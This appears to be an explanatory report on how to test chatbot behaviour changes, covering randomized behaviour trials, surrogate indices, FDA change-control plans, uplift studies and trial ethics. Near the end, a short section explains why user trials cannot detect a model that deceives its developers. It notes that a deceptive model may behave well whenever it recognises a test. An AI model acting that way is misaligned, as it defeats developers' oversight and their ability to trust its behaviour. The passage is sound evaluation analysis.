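Researchers can at least use one version throughout a trial, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls pinning. Ibrahim and colleagues pinned a dated version of GPT-4o, along with the settings that control the randomness and maximum length of its replies. Pinning the model isn't enough if the company changes the system prompt, memory or safety filters around it.

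Researchers who use an open model can keep a copy and run it again years later. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may update or retire it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment or score the old version on a new test. Researchers can partly make up for this by running a wide range of test prompts and saving the replies before the retirement date.

Updating the model during a trial mixes the effects under two models into one result, though the groups remain comparable if both get the update on the same day. Suppose a flattering version lowers social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations with the old model and has no effect with the new one, which arrives when half the participants have finished. The researchers would measure a drop of about 0.10, which is wrong for both models. If they had logged which model produced each conversation, they could estimate the two effects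 separately, but each estimate would have a margin of error about 40% wider than one from the full sample.

The update may also weaken the behavior being tested. A system prompt that made the old model flattering might make the new one merely polite, so the researchers would have to check the behavior again after the switch.

### Testing a behavior instead of a version

Pinning also prevents improvements. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, argue that freezing a health app for a trial keeps developers from fixing its defects, and that the product may be out of date by the time the trial ends. They propose testing the principle behind the app and letting developers improve everything else.

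Before the trial, the researchers write down how the app is supposed to help people and which outcome it should improve, and both must stay the same. Mohr and colleagues use the example of MyFitnessPal, which helps people lose weight by setting goals, logging what they eat and showing their progress. The developers could add barcode scanning, because it only makes logging easier. A social network would probably add a new influence, such as feeling accountable to friends, and the trial could no longer show whether goals and logging had worked.

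For a chatbot, the researchers might state that they are testing whether correcting mistaken users, instead of agreeing with them, improves users' satisfaction with other people over three months. The developer could then fix bugs for both groups. It could also switch both groups to a newer model, provided the two groups' versions still differed as much in how often they agreed with mistaken users. Improving the chatbot's memory for only one group would spoil the comparison.

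This flexibility could let people steer the trial toward a favorable result. Mohr and colleagues suggest hiding the control group's results from the people who decide on changes. In a behavior trial, where both groups use a chatbot, those people could be shown only the two groups' combined data.

*A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* describes another proposal, in which a health service continuously compares several apps and drops the inferior ones. This could work for symptoms that respond within weeks. It is less suited to slow harms, such as damage to friendships, because the service might choose an app before they became measurable.

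### Placing new models on the trial's scale

If the trial tested a behavior, researchers can measure that behavior in each new model without recruiting anyone. Kirk and colleagues did this for warmth. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for how much it sought a relationship with the user. GPT-4.1 also scored the steered Llama at all five strengths from the trial, so researchers can match a new model to the steering strength at which Llama got the same score.

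The median model released in 2025 matched a steering strength of λ = 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39). This is between the unsteered Llama and λ = 0.5, the strength at which people found the chatbot most engaging and became most attached to it. Models had been getting warmer by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale (0.69 to 1.21).

In a separate test, raising λ by 1 raised Llama's score by 2.39 points. At that rate, one year's trend of 0.95 points equals about 0.40 on the λ scale (0.95 / 2.39), which would put the median model of 2026 at about 0.68, beyond the peak. This projection is rough because the separate test used different prompts and a different judge, and developers may have changed their approach.

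A developer could use the scale to predict the effect of a release. Suppose its current model matches 0.28 and its new one matches 0.50. In the trial, the warm versions had an average strength of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, and people were 6.0 points sadder at the end of the week's conversations with the warm ones. A straight line between these averages gives:

**predicted change = 6.0 × (0.50 − 0.28) / (0.75 + 0.75) ≈ 0.9 points out of 100**

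The straight line gives a rough estimate, but the true relationship is curved, so the developer should use the curve the researchers fitted. The method would be much less reliable for a model warmer than Llama was at λ = 1, because no participant in the trial used a model that warm.

### Do equal scores mean equal effects?

The prediction assumes above all that two models with the same score affect people in the same way. The rubric covers traits such as humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. One model could earn a 7 by joking and another by asking perceptive questions about the user's divorce. People might tire of the first model but grow attached to the second.

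A newer model may also differ in ways the rubric doesn't measure. For example, people may rely more on a warm chatbot if its advice is good. In Llama, sycophancy increased along with warmth, so a new model that is warm but not sycophantic could match Llama's warmth score and still have different effects. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues has a similar complication, because the sycophantic version's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of other people. A developer should score several behaviors and rely on an old trial only when the new model's scores are similar across them.

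The judge must also treat all models alike. If it scores every model too low by the same amount, including the steered Llama, the match doesn't change. But if it favors the style of models from its own developer, it will place those models too high. The judge scored only one reply to each prompt, whereas participants talked to the chatbot every weekday for a month, so a model that starts out formal and becomes affectionate over a long conversation could score too low.

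Researchers can test whether equal scores have equal effects. They could assign people to the old or new model at one of two matched levels of warmth, and check whether warmth makes the same difference in both models. Detecting a discrepancy of 0.1 standard deviations between the two effects would take about 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or 12,560 in total.

An easier check would be to let people try both models at the same warmth score. If they found one much warmer than the other, the rubric would have missed something. Even if they found the two equally warm, the models could still have different effects after a month.

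### When a quick measure can replace an outcome

A developer that predicts loneliness from a warmth score is using the score as a surrogate. Medical researchers have long used surrogates too, because they can measure blood pressure within weeks but may wait years to count heart attacks. Kaur notes that a surrogate supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned.

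In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, once researchers know a person's value on it, also knowing which treatment the person received does not improve their prediction of the outcome. Ratings would meet this strict condition only if they captured every way a behavior change affects well-being.

A single measure seldom does that, so the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a surrogate index. A company would start with past users for whom it has both quick measures, such as ratings and return visits, and a later well-being score. It would use their data to build a formula that predicts the later score, then apply the formula to everyone in a new A/B test. In simplified form, the definition in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is:

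**index = E[Y | S, X]**

**estimated effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version**

Y is the later outcome, S is the set of quick measures, and X is what the company knew about the person before the test. E[Y | S, X] means the average outcome among past users with the same S and X.

The estimate is valid under three assumptions. First, people must get their version by chance or, once the company accounts for X, for reasons unrelated to how they would fare. Second, the quick measures must meet Prentice's condition. Third, those measures must predict the outcome in the new test just as they did among past users, an assumption that *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls comparability.

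Suppose a company has asked past users whether they like its chatbot and measured their well-being three months later. Those who liked it averaged 60 out of 100, and the others averaged 50. The company then tests a warmer version, which leads another 200 people in every 1,000 to like the chatbot but changes nobody's well-being.

| | Old version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| People who like the chatbot | 500 | 700 |
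| Their average well-being | 60 | 57.1 |
| People who do not like it | 500 | 300 |
| Their average well-being | 50 | 50 |
| Average predicted by the index | 55 | 57 |
| Actual average | 55 | 55 |

The index predicts a gain of 2 points, but the actual gain is zero. Happier people were more likely to like the old version, so liking predicted well-being without causing it. Prentice's condition fails because people who like the chatbot average 60 with the old version and 57.1 with the warmer one. But the company can discover this only by measuring well-being in both groups, which it had hoped to avoid. The example resembles the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people liked the warm versions more but had the same emotional health.

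A surrogate can even improve while the outcome it stands in for gets worse, which is known as the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes loyal subscribers much more active but slightly discourages people who are likely to cancel, so average activity rises while retention falls.

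An index can also seem more certain than it is. Sigerson and colleagues warn that its confidence intervals are often much narrower than those for the long-term outcome itself. The intervals allow for chance but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. A permanent change to a product breaks the usual assumptions, because it keeps affecting people after the company has recorded the quick measures.

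### Evidence from many experiments

Surrogates have worked well for some business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index soon became indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases.

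These results are weak evidence about well-being, because the companies were mostly using early business measures to predict later ones. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues convened also said that reversals, though rare, are more common when a company changes the quality of its content. Facebook, for example, removed some of its protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Making a chatbot more flattering may be more like changing the quality of content than like redesigning a menu.

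A company can validate a surrogate more convincingly by comparing effects across many randomized trials. If ratings are a good surrogate for well-being, the changes that raise ratings most should also improve well-being most. Random assignment within each trial avoids the error in the table.

However, across many small trials, chance can make ratings look like a valid surrogate for well-being when they aren't. If one group happens to include a few more happy people, both its ratings and its well-being will be slightly higher, even when the versions have identical effects. One remedy is to split each trial's participants into two random halves, then estimate the effect on ratings from one half and the effect on well-being from the other.

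The trials must also resemble the change the company wants to predict. A surrogate that works for changes in warmth may fail for changes in memory. It can also fail once a team starts trying to raise it. One expert gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

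### How many behavior trials a company would need

A developer could use behavior trials, offline measurements and A/B tests in sequence. For example, it could first run trials to learn how much a given change in sycophancy affects people. For each new version, it would measure sycophancy offline and use the trial results to predict the effect. It would then run an A/B test to check whether live users reacted as the trial participants had. If they did not, or if the offline scores fell outside the range covered by the trials, the developer would run a new trial.

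According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimating a surrogate index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. An index of five quick measures would need at least five long trials, plus more to check its predictions.

Even with a single measure, the number of trials depends on how much the effect of the same behavior change varies between models. Let τ be the standard deviation of that variation and SE the standard error of one trial. If researchers have run k trials of equal size, each on a different model, the uncertainty about the effect in the next model is:

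**standard error of the prediction = √(τ² + (τ² + SE²) / k)**

The table shows the resulting 95% margins of error for trials with 800 people per group (SE = 0.05), assuming τ is known.

| Number of trials | Effects vary little between models (τ = 0.02) | Effects vary more (τ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.11 | ±0.17 |
| 4 | ±0.07 | ±0.12 |
| 10 | ±0.05 | ±0.11 |
| 40 | ±0.04 | ±0.10 |

If effects vary little between models, ten trials with 16,000 participants in total would be enough to predict the next model's effect quite well. If effects vary more, the prediction would have a margin of about 0.10 even after 40 trials, because more trials on old models cannot remove the real differences between them and the new one. A developer that wanted to rule out a worsening of 0.10 would then have to test the new model.

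Researchers don't yet know τ for any of these behaviors, because the few behavior trials they have run varied different behaviors and measured different outcomes. Repeating one trial on several models would therefore be more useful for estimating τ than testing another behavior once.

### Change-control plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. It normally evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission when the device needs to change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In 2019, the FDA proposed an alternative for AI software, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations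 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

*FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation on mental health devices, describes the three parts of a plan. The right-hand column shows what a chatbot developer might write in each.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | Possible version for a chatbot |
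|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and how the device should perform afterward | Reduce agreement with mistaken users and keep warmth between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release the changes | Score each version with the same prompts and judge, and run a new trial if a score leaves the tested range |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Predict the effect on loneliness since the last trial, as well as since the last version |

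Assessing all the changes together matters because small effects can add up. Five updates that each increase loneliness by 0.03 standard deviations would increase it by 0.15 in total, even though each might pass a test with a margin of 0.10 when compared only with the version before it.

Plans are harder to write for generative AI, because a new model can differ from the old one in ways that nobody listed. Guerrieri asked how specific the planned changes could be and what limits a plan should place on automatic updates. Many manufacturers also build their devices on another company's model. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers can detect and respond to updates to such a model, for example through contracts or technical controls. The FDA also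 suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models for device manufacturers to cite in their own submissions.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, neither draft nor final guidance. One approach it raises is to combine benchmarks with clinical confirmation before release. After a change, the manufacturer would test the device again on the same capabilities, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* by the consultancy Innolitics. This is much like measuring a new chatbot's warmth on an old trial's scale, and it relies on the same assumption. If the updated device gets the same scores but patients respond to it differently, the benchmark will not reveal the difference. The FDA has also asked whether closer monitoring after release could compensate for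 greater uncertainty beforehand.

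## Whether trials should be required before a change is released

In the United States, a company can change how a general-purpose chatbot behaves without running a trial. Such chatbots fall outside the FDA's oversight, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. People who want firmer rules disagree about when a trial should be required. Some would require one for any claim of health benefit, and others only for large or risky changes. A third group would let companies release changes quickly, provided they monitor the results and can undo mistakes.

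### Trials for any health claim

The FDA already applies roughly this rule to medical devices. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, and the FDA infers that intention partly from how the maker describes the product. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while one sold for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not.

FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for a November advisory meeting, explains that trials of such products are usually randomized because many people in mental health studies improve on a placebo. The control group should get something that matches the product in everything except its therapeutic element. Such a trial is close to a behavior trial.

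The main argument for the rule is that people cannot check a health claim themselves. Someone who believes a chatbot treats depression may put off seeing a doctor, so a false claim can hurt them even if the chatbot itself is harmless. The company can afford to test the claim, or it can avoid the cost by not making the claim.

At the meeting, the FDA asked its advisory committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot, prescribed to an adult with major depression who had refused other therapy. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee felt that waitlists "may not be ideal controls." It was more comfortable with such a device for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. For a version sold without a prescription that diagnosed people on its own, the committee wanted independent researchers to run high-quality trials over a substantial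 period. It also suggested testing whether the chatbot did as well alone as with human involvement, which would require a non-inferiority margin.

The FDA then asked about a version for depressed children, and the 11 advisers were silent. Law360 reported that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." The committee's advice does not bind the FDA, and its published summary gives no minimum length or size for a trial.

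Companies can meet this kind of standard. In October 2026, the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. According to *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026), the app's maker had results from a phase 3 trial, the late stage of testing that usually precedes approval. But no company has yet won authorization for a generative product, although the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI by September 2026.

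The rule is weak because it covers a company's health claims but not its chatbot's behavior. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT. The rule would not require a trial of any change to how ChatGPT answers them, as long as OpenAI did not call the change a treatment.

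### Trials for large or risky changes

A rule could instead depend on how much harm a change might do. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA proposed judging a device's risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong answer would be. The amount of evidence required could then rise with the risk, so chatbot developers would need more evidence for a change in crisis handling than for a change in how often the chatbot uses emojis.

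This approach reserves trials for the changes where they could prevent the most harm, and it has industry support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) endorsed the two-part assessment but warned that a framework poorly calibrated in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for the trials, but its concern about delay is still valid.

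However, a company may not know in advance which changes are risky. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update proactively. Afterward, it concluded that no launch is really small. A company that decides for itself whether a change needs a trial also has an incentive to call the change minor.

Regulators could reduce this problem by tying the requirement to offline scores, as in a change-control plan. This would work only for behaviors the company measures, and OpenAI did not yet measure sycophancy.

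The FDA has not settled the details for medical devices either. Covington points out that the discussion paper does not specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In September 2026, the FDA listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as in preparation.

### Fast release with monitoring and rollback

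OpenAI defends a faster approach. After the GPT-4o rollback, it promised to let behavior problems block a launch, but it also argued that evaluations will never catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. The company said it would therefore "keep moving quickly to fix issues and prevent harm." A live release, like an A/B test, also reaches users whom a recruited trial would miss.

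The FDA is trying something similar in a pilot program called TEMPO. Participating companies may ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before marketing, while they collect and share data on how their devices perform. MedTech Dive reported that two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, joined in August 2026, bringing the total to four.

Limbic provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. It will offer this therapy to people with clinically significant depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, argues that existing rules predate generative AI and that the FDA pilot lets companies use the technology responsibly.

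Without a control group, outcome data from a release like this can be misleading, because people often improve without treatment, as those on the Therabot waitlist did. The FDA could ask companies to randomize who gets the service first, or to give everyone the service and randomize one feature of it. Either would provide a comparison without keeping the product off the market.

### Cost, delay and the harm of waiting

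Cost is a poor reason for a large company not to run trials. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 3,140 people split between two groups. At $80 per person, one trial would cost about $250,000 and five trials a year would cost about $1.25 million, not including staff. A start-up might not be able to afford even one trial.

Time is a bigger obstacle. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, or one every ten weeks. A trial with a month of recruitment, three months of follow-up and a month of analysis would take about 22 weeks, by which time two more updates would be ready.

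Waiting can also hurt people. If OpenAI had held back its October 2025 update on sensitive conversations for 22 weeks, people in crisis would have kept getting the older model's answers, which clinicians had rated as worse. The older model had not passed a trial either. A rule that blocks every untested change keeps the existing version in use, even if that version is more dangerous.

A simple model shows when the wait is worthwhile. Suppose a change has probability p of being good for users. In each week of use, it does an amount of good b if it is good and an amount of harm h if it is bad. A company that releases the change immediately will notice a bad one after D weeks and roll it back. A company that runs a trial first makes everyone wait T weeks but never releases a bad change. Running the trial first is better if:

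**(1 − p) × h × D > p × b × T**

Suppose 80% of changes are good, a bad change does as much harm per week as a good one does good, and the trial takes 22 weeks. The trial is then worth the wait only if the company would otherwise take more than 88 weeks to notice a bad change. If the weekly harm from a bad change is four times the weekly benefit from a good one, the threshold falls to 22 weeks.

OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, so by this reasoning a trial was not the best protection against it. But a company that never asks users about loneliness might not notice even after ten years that a change had made them lonelier. The case for a trial is therefore strongest when the harm is slow and does not show up in usage logs. It is also strong when rolling back the change cannot undo the harm.

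In the model, a trial always gives the right answer and nobody benefits until it ends. A company could avoid most of the delay by releasing the change to everyone except a holdout group of consenting users. Regulators could require results within six months of release instead of before it. They could also require the company to roll back the change if the results reach a margin set in advance. A holdout is hard to defend for an urgent fix to crisis handling, so a company could release the fix to everyone and later test refinements of it against each other.

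### Which claims need a trial

Whatever rule a regulator chooses, companies can match each claim to evidence that is able to support it.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Answers are less sycophantic" | Offline evaluation of both versions on the same prompts, with judges checked against people | Whether users are better off |
| "Users prefer it" | A/B test on live users | Whether the version they prefer is good for them |
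| "Users are less lonely" | Behavior trial that measures loneliness for weeks or months, including among people who stop using the chatbot | Whether they would be less lonely with no chatbot |
| "Fewer suicides" | Randomized rollout linked to death records, with hundreds of thousands of people per group | Effects too small for the rollout to detect |
| "The model will not deceive its developers" | No trial of user outcomes; only partial evidence from tests that tempt the model to deceive, monitoring of its work and study of its internal calculations | How it behaves in situations that the tests did not reproduce |

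Even demanding offline evaluations support only claims about a model's answers. Suhas BN and colleagues argue that no AI mental health system should be deployed until it passes tests in five areas: following the therapy protocol, avoiding invented facts, staying consistent, handling crises safely and working equally well for different groups of people. These tests could keep a bad product off the market, but passing all five would not show that patients recover.

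#### Why user trials cannot detect deception of developers

A trial of user outcomes compares groups of people, but the claim about deception concerns how a model treats its developers. Everyone in a group talks to the same model, so recruiting 10,000 more people would improve the estimate of how users fare but would not show what the model does when its developer asks it to report its own mistakes.

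A model that deceives its developers could still give users excellent advice and leave them less lonely than an honest model does. A trial that found these benefits would be correct, but it would give no evidence about whether the developers can trust the model.

Developers therefore have to look for deception directly. Passing a test for deception is weaker evidence than passing a test for most other behaviors, because models can sometimes recognize tests, and a deceptive model may mislead its developers by behaving well whenever it recognizes one.

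#### What uplift studies add

An uplift study is a trial that measures how much AI improves people's performance at a task, but "uplift" has no agreed meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organization RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute has used it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

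These trials can support the claim that a model does not help people harm others, which neither user outcomes nor offline scores can support. In 2025, several companies released new models with added safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

In an uplift study, researchers might give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. They would let half use the model and half use only the internet, then compare success rates. To test a behavior change, such as a new policy of refusing certain biology questions, they would give both groups the model and turn on the refusals for only one group.

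If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, researchers need about 200 people per group to detect the difference. If the rates are 1% and 2%, they need about 2,300 per group. A study of 50 people that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence of safety. As with other claims of no harm, researchers need to set in advance the largest uplift they would accept.

Uplift studies also have limitations. A paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone with a real motive, and people get better at using AI over time. *Principles and Guidelines* cites interviews with 16 researchers who have run such trials. They said that models change, participants differ widely in their experience of AI, and it is hard to control who uses what in real-world settings.

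### The ethics of experimenting on users

Few users know when they are in an A/B test. The best-known controversy over experiments on users concerned a Facebook study, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock. For one week in 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 people saw from their friends. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves (d = 0.02).

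The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Many people objected, and the journal published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Facebook had not known beforehand that the effect would be tiny, and nobody in the study had agreed to let the company try to change their mood.

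People may also object to an experiment even when they don't object to either option it compares. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and could print it on their badges or on a poster. People tended to accept either policy for all patients but were more likely to object if the hospital randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better.

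This reaction is hard to defend when nobody knows which policy is better. A company that gives everyone an untested version is also experimenting on its users, but without a control group to show whether the version hurt them. If companies are criticized only for the experiments they publish, they have a reason to publish fewer.

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) disputes how common the reaction is. It found that people did not dislike a corporate experiment more than they disliked its worst condition. On this view, people who object to an experiment usually object to one of the policies in it. Both findings suggest that a company running a behavior trial should include only versions it would be willing to give everyone, and should explain why it does not know which is better.

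#### Assigning people to a suspect behavior

That precaution is harder to follow when researchers want to study a behavior because they suspect it is harmful. Medical researchers generally require equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A trial comparing two reasonable responses to a suicidal user, such as repeating a hotline number and asking what stops the person from calling, would meet this condition. A trial that included a response encouraging suicide would fail it, even if the participants had consented.

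Sycophancy is a less clear case. The evidence suggests that it does slight harm over three weeks, but nobody knows what it does over a year. The risk of a trial depends on which version participants would otherwise use. If the deployed chatbot is already sycophantic, researchers can assign half the participants to a less sycophantic version and leave the rest with the deployed one, so nobody is exposed to more flattery than before. A trial of a chatbot built to be unusually sycophantic exposes people to a new risk, so it needs a stronger justification, a short duration and staff who can stop it early.

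Researchers would normally exclude people prone to delusions from a trial of extra flattery, so developers would learn little about the users they worry about most. Testing a reduction in flattery is a safer way to include these users, with close monitoring and an agreement to move everyone to the better version once the results are clear.

Researchers can get consent without invalidating the experiment by telling people that they will get one of several versions, describing the possible risks, and waiting until the end to reveal which version each person had. A company could ask its users for consent the same way and make it easy for them to leave.

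TEMPO may offer patients less protection than this. PolicyRisk's *FDA's TEMPO Pilot Speeds Up Safe Digital Health Device Access*, a summary of the official notice, lists informed consent and ethics review rules among those that companies may ask the FDA not to enforce. This does not show that the FDA has agreed to any such request. But people with depression who try an unauthorized AI therapist need those protections at least as much as volunteers in an ordinary trial do.

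### Standards for reporting a trial

Existing standards help readers judge a trial but do not define when a company must run one. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting medical trials, including the algorithm version, how researchers handled updates and how people interacted with the system. A companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before a trial. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that both assume a medical setting and a product that stays the same. For a behavior trial, researchers should also report the system prompt, the memory settings and how they checked that the versions behaved differently.

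*Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines and a template for stating results. Applied to the three-week sycophancy trial, the template would give roughly this statement: "Over three weeks, among about 680 paid volunteers discussing personal problems, assignment to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o rather than a neutral version lowered satisfaction with social interactions by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.35). Applying this result to other models or users requires more evidence." The claim "Our new model is safer" does not fit the template because it doesn't specify an outcome, comparison or period.

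The guidelines' significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims is harder to apply to safety because, as with guardrail metrics in an A/B test, a threshold this strict suits claims of benefit better than warnings of harm. The drop in satisfaction (p ≈ 0.009) and the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI (p = 0.03) both miss it. Caution is still reasonable, since *Principles and Guidelines* reports that when other teams repeat studies in the social and behavioral sciences, the effects are typically less than half the original size.

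The guidelines also define levels of openness for researchers. At the lowest level, researchers disclose whether they registered a plan and shared their data. At higher levels, they share the materials, an independent party such as an auditor checks them, and other teams repeat the analysis or the trial. A company that says only that its A/B tests looked good has not reached the lowest level.

No one has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines makes trials better. The researchers who wrote them want experts to review and pilot them before anyone uses them for governance or policy decisions, so a regulator that made them binding now would go further than the researchers recommend.
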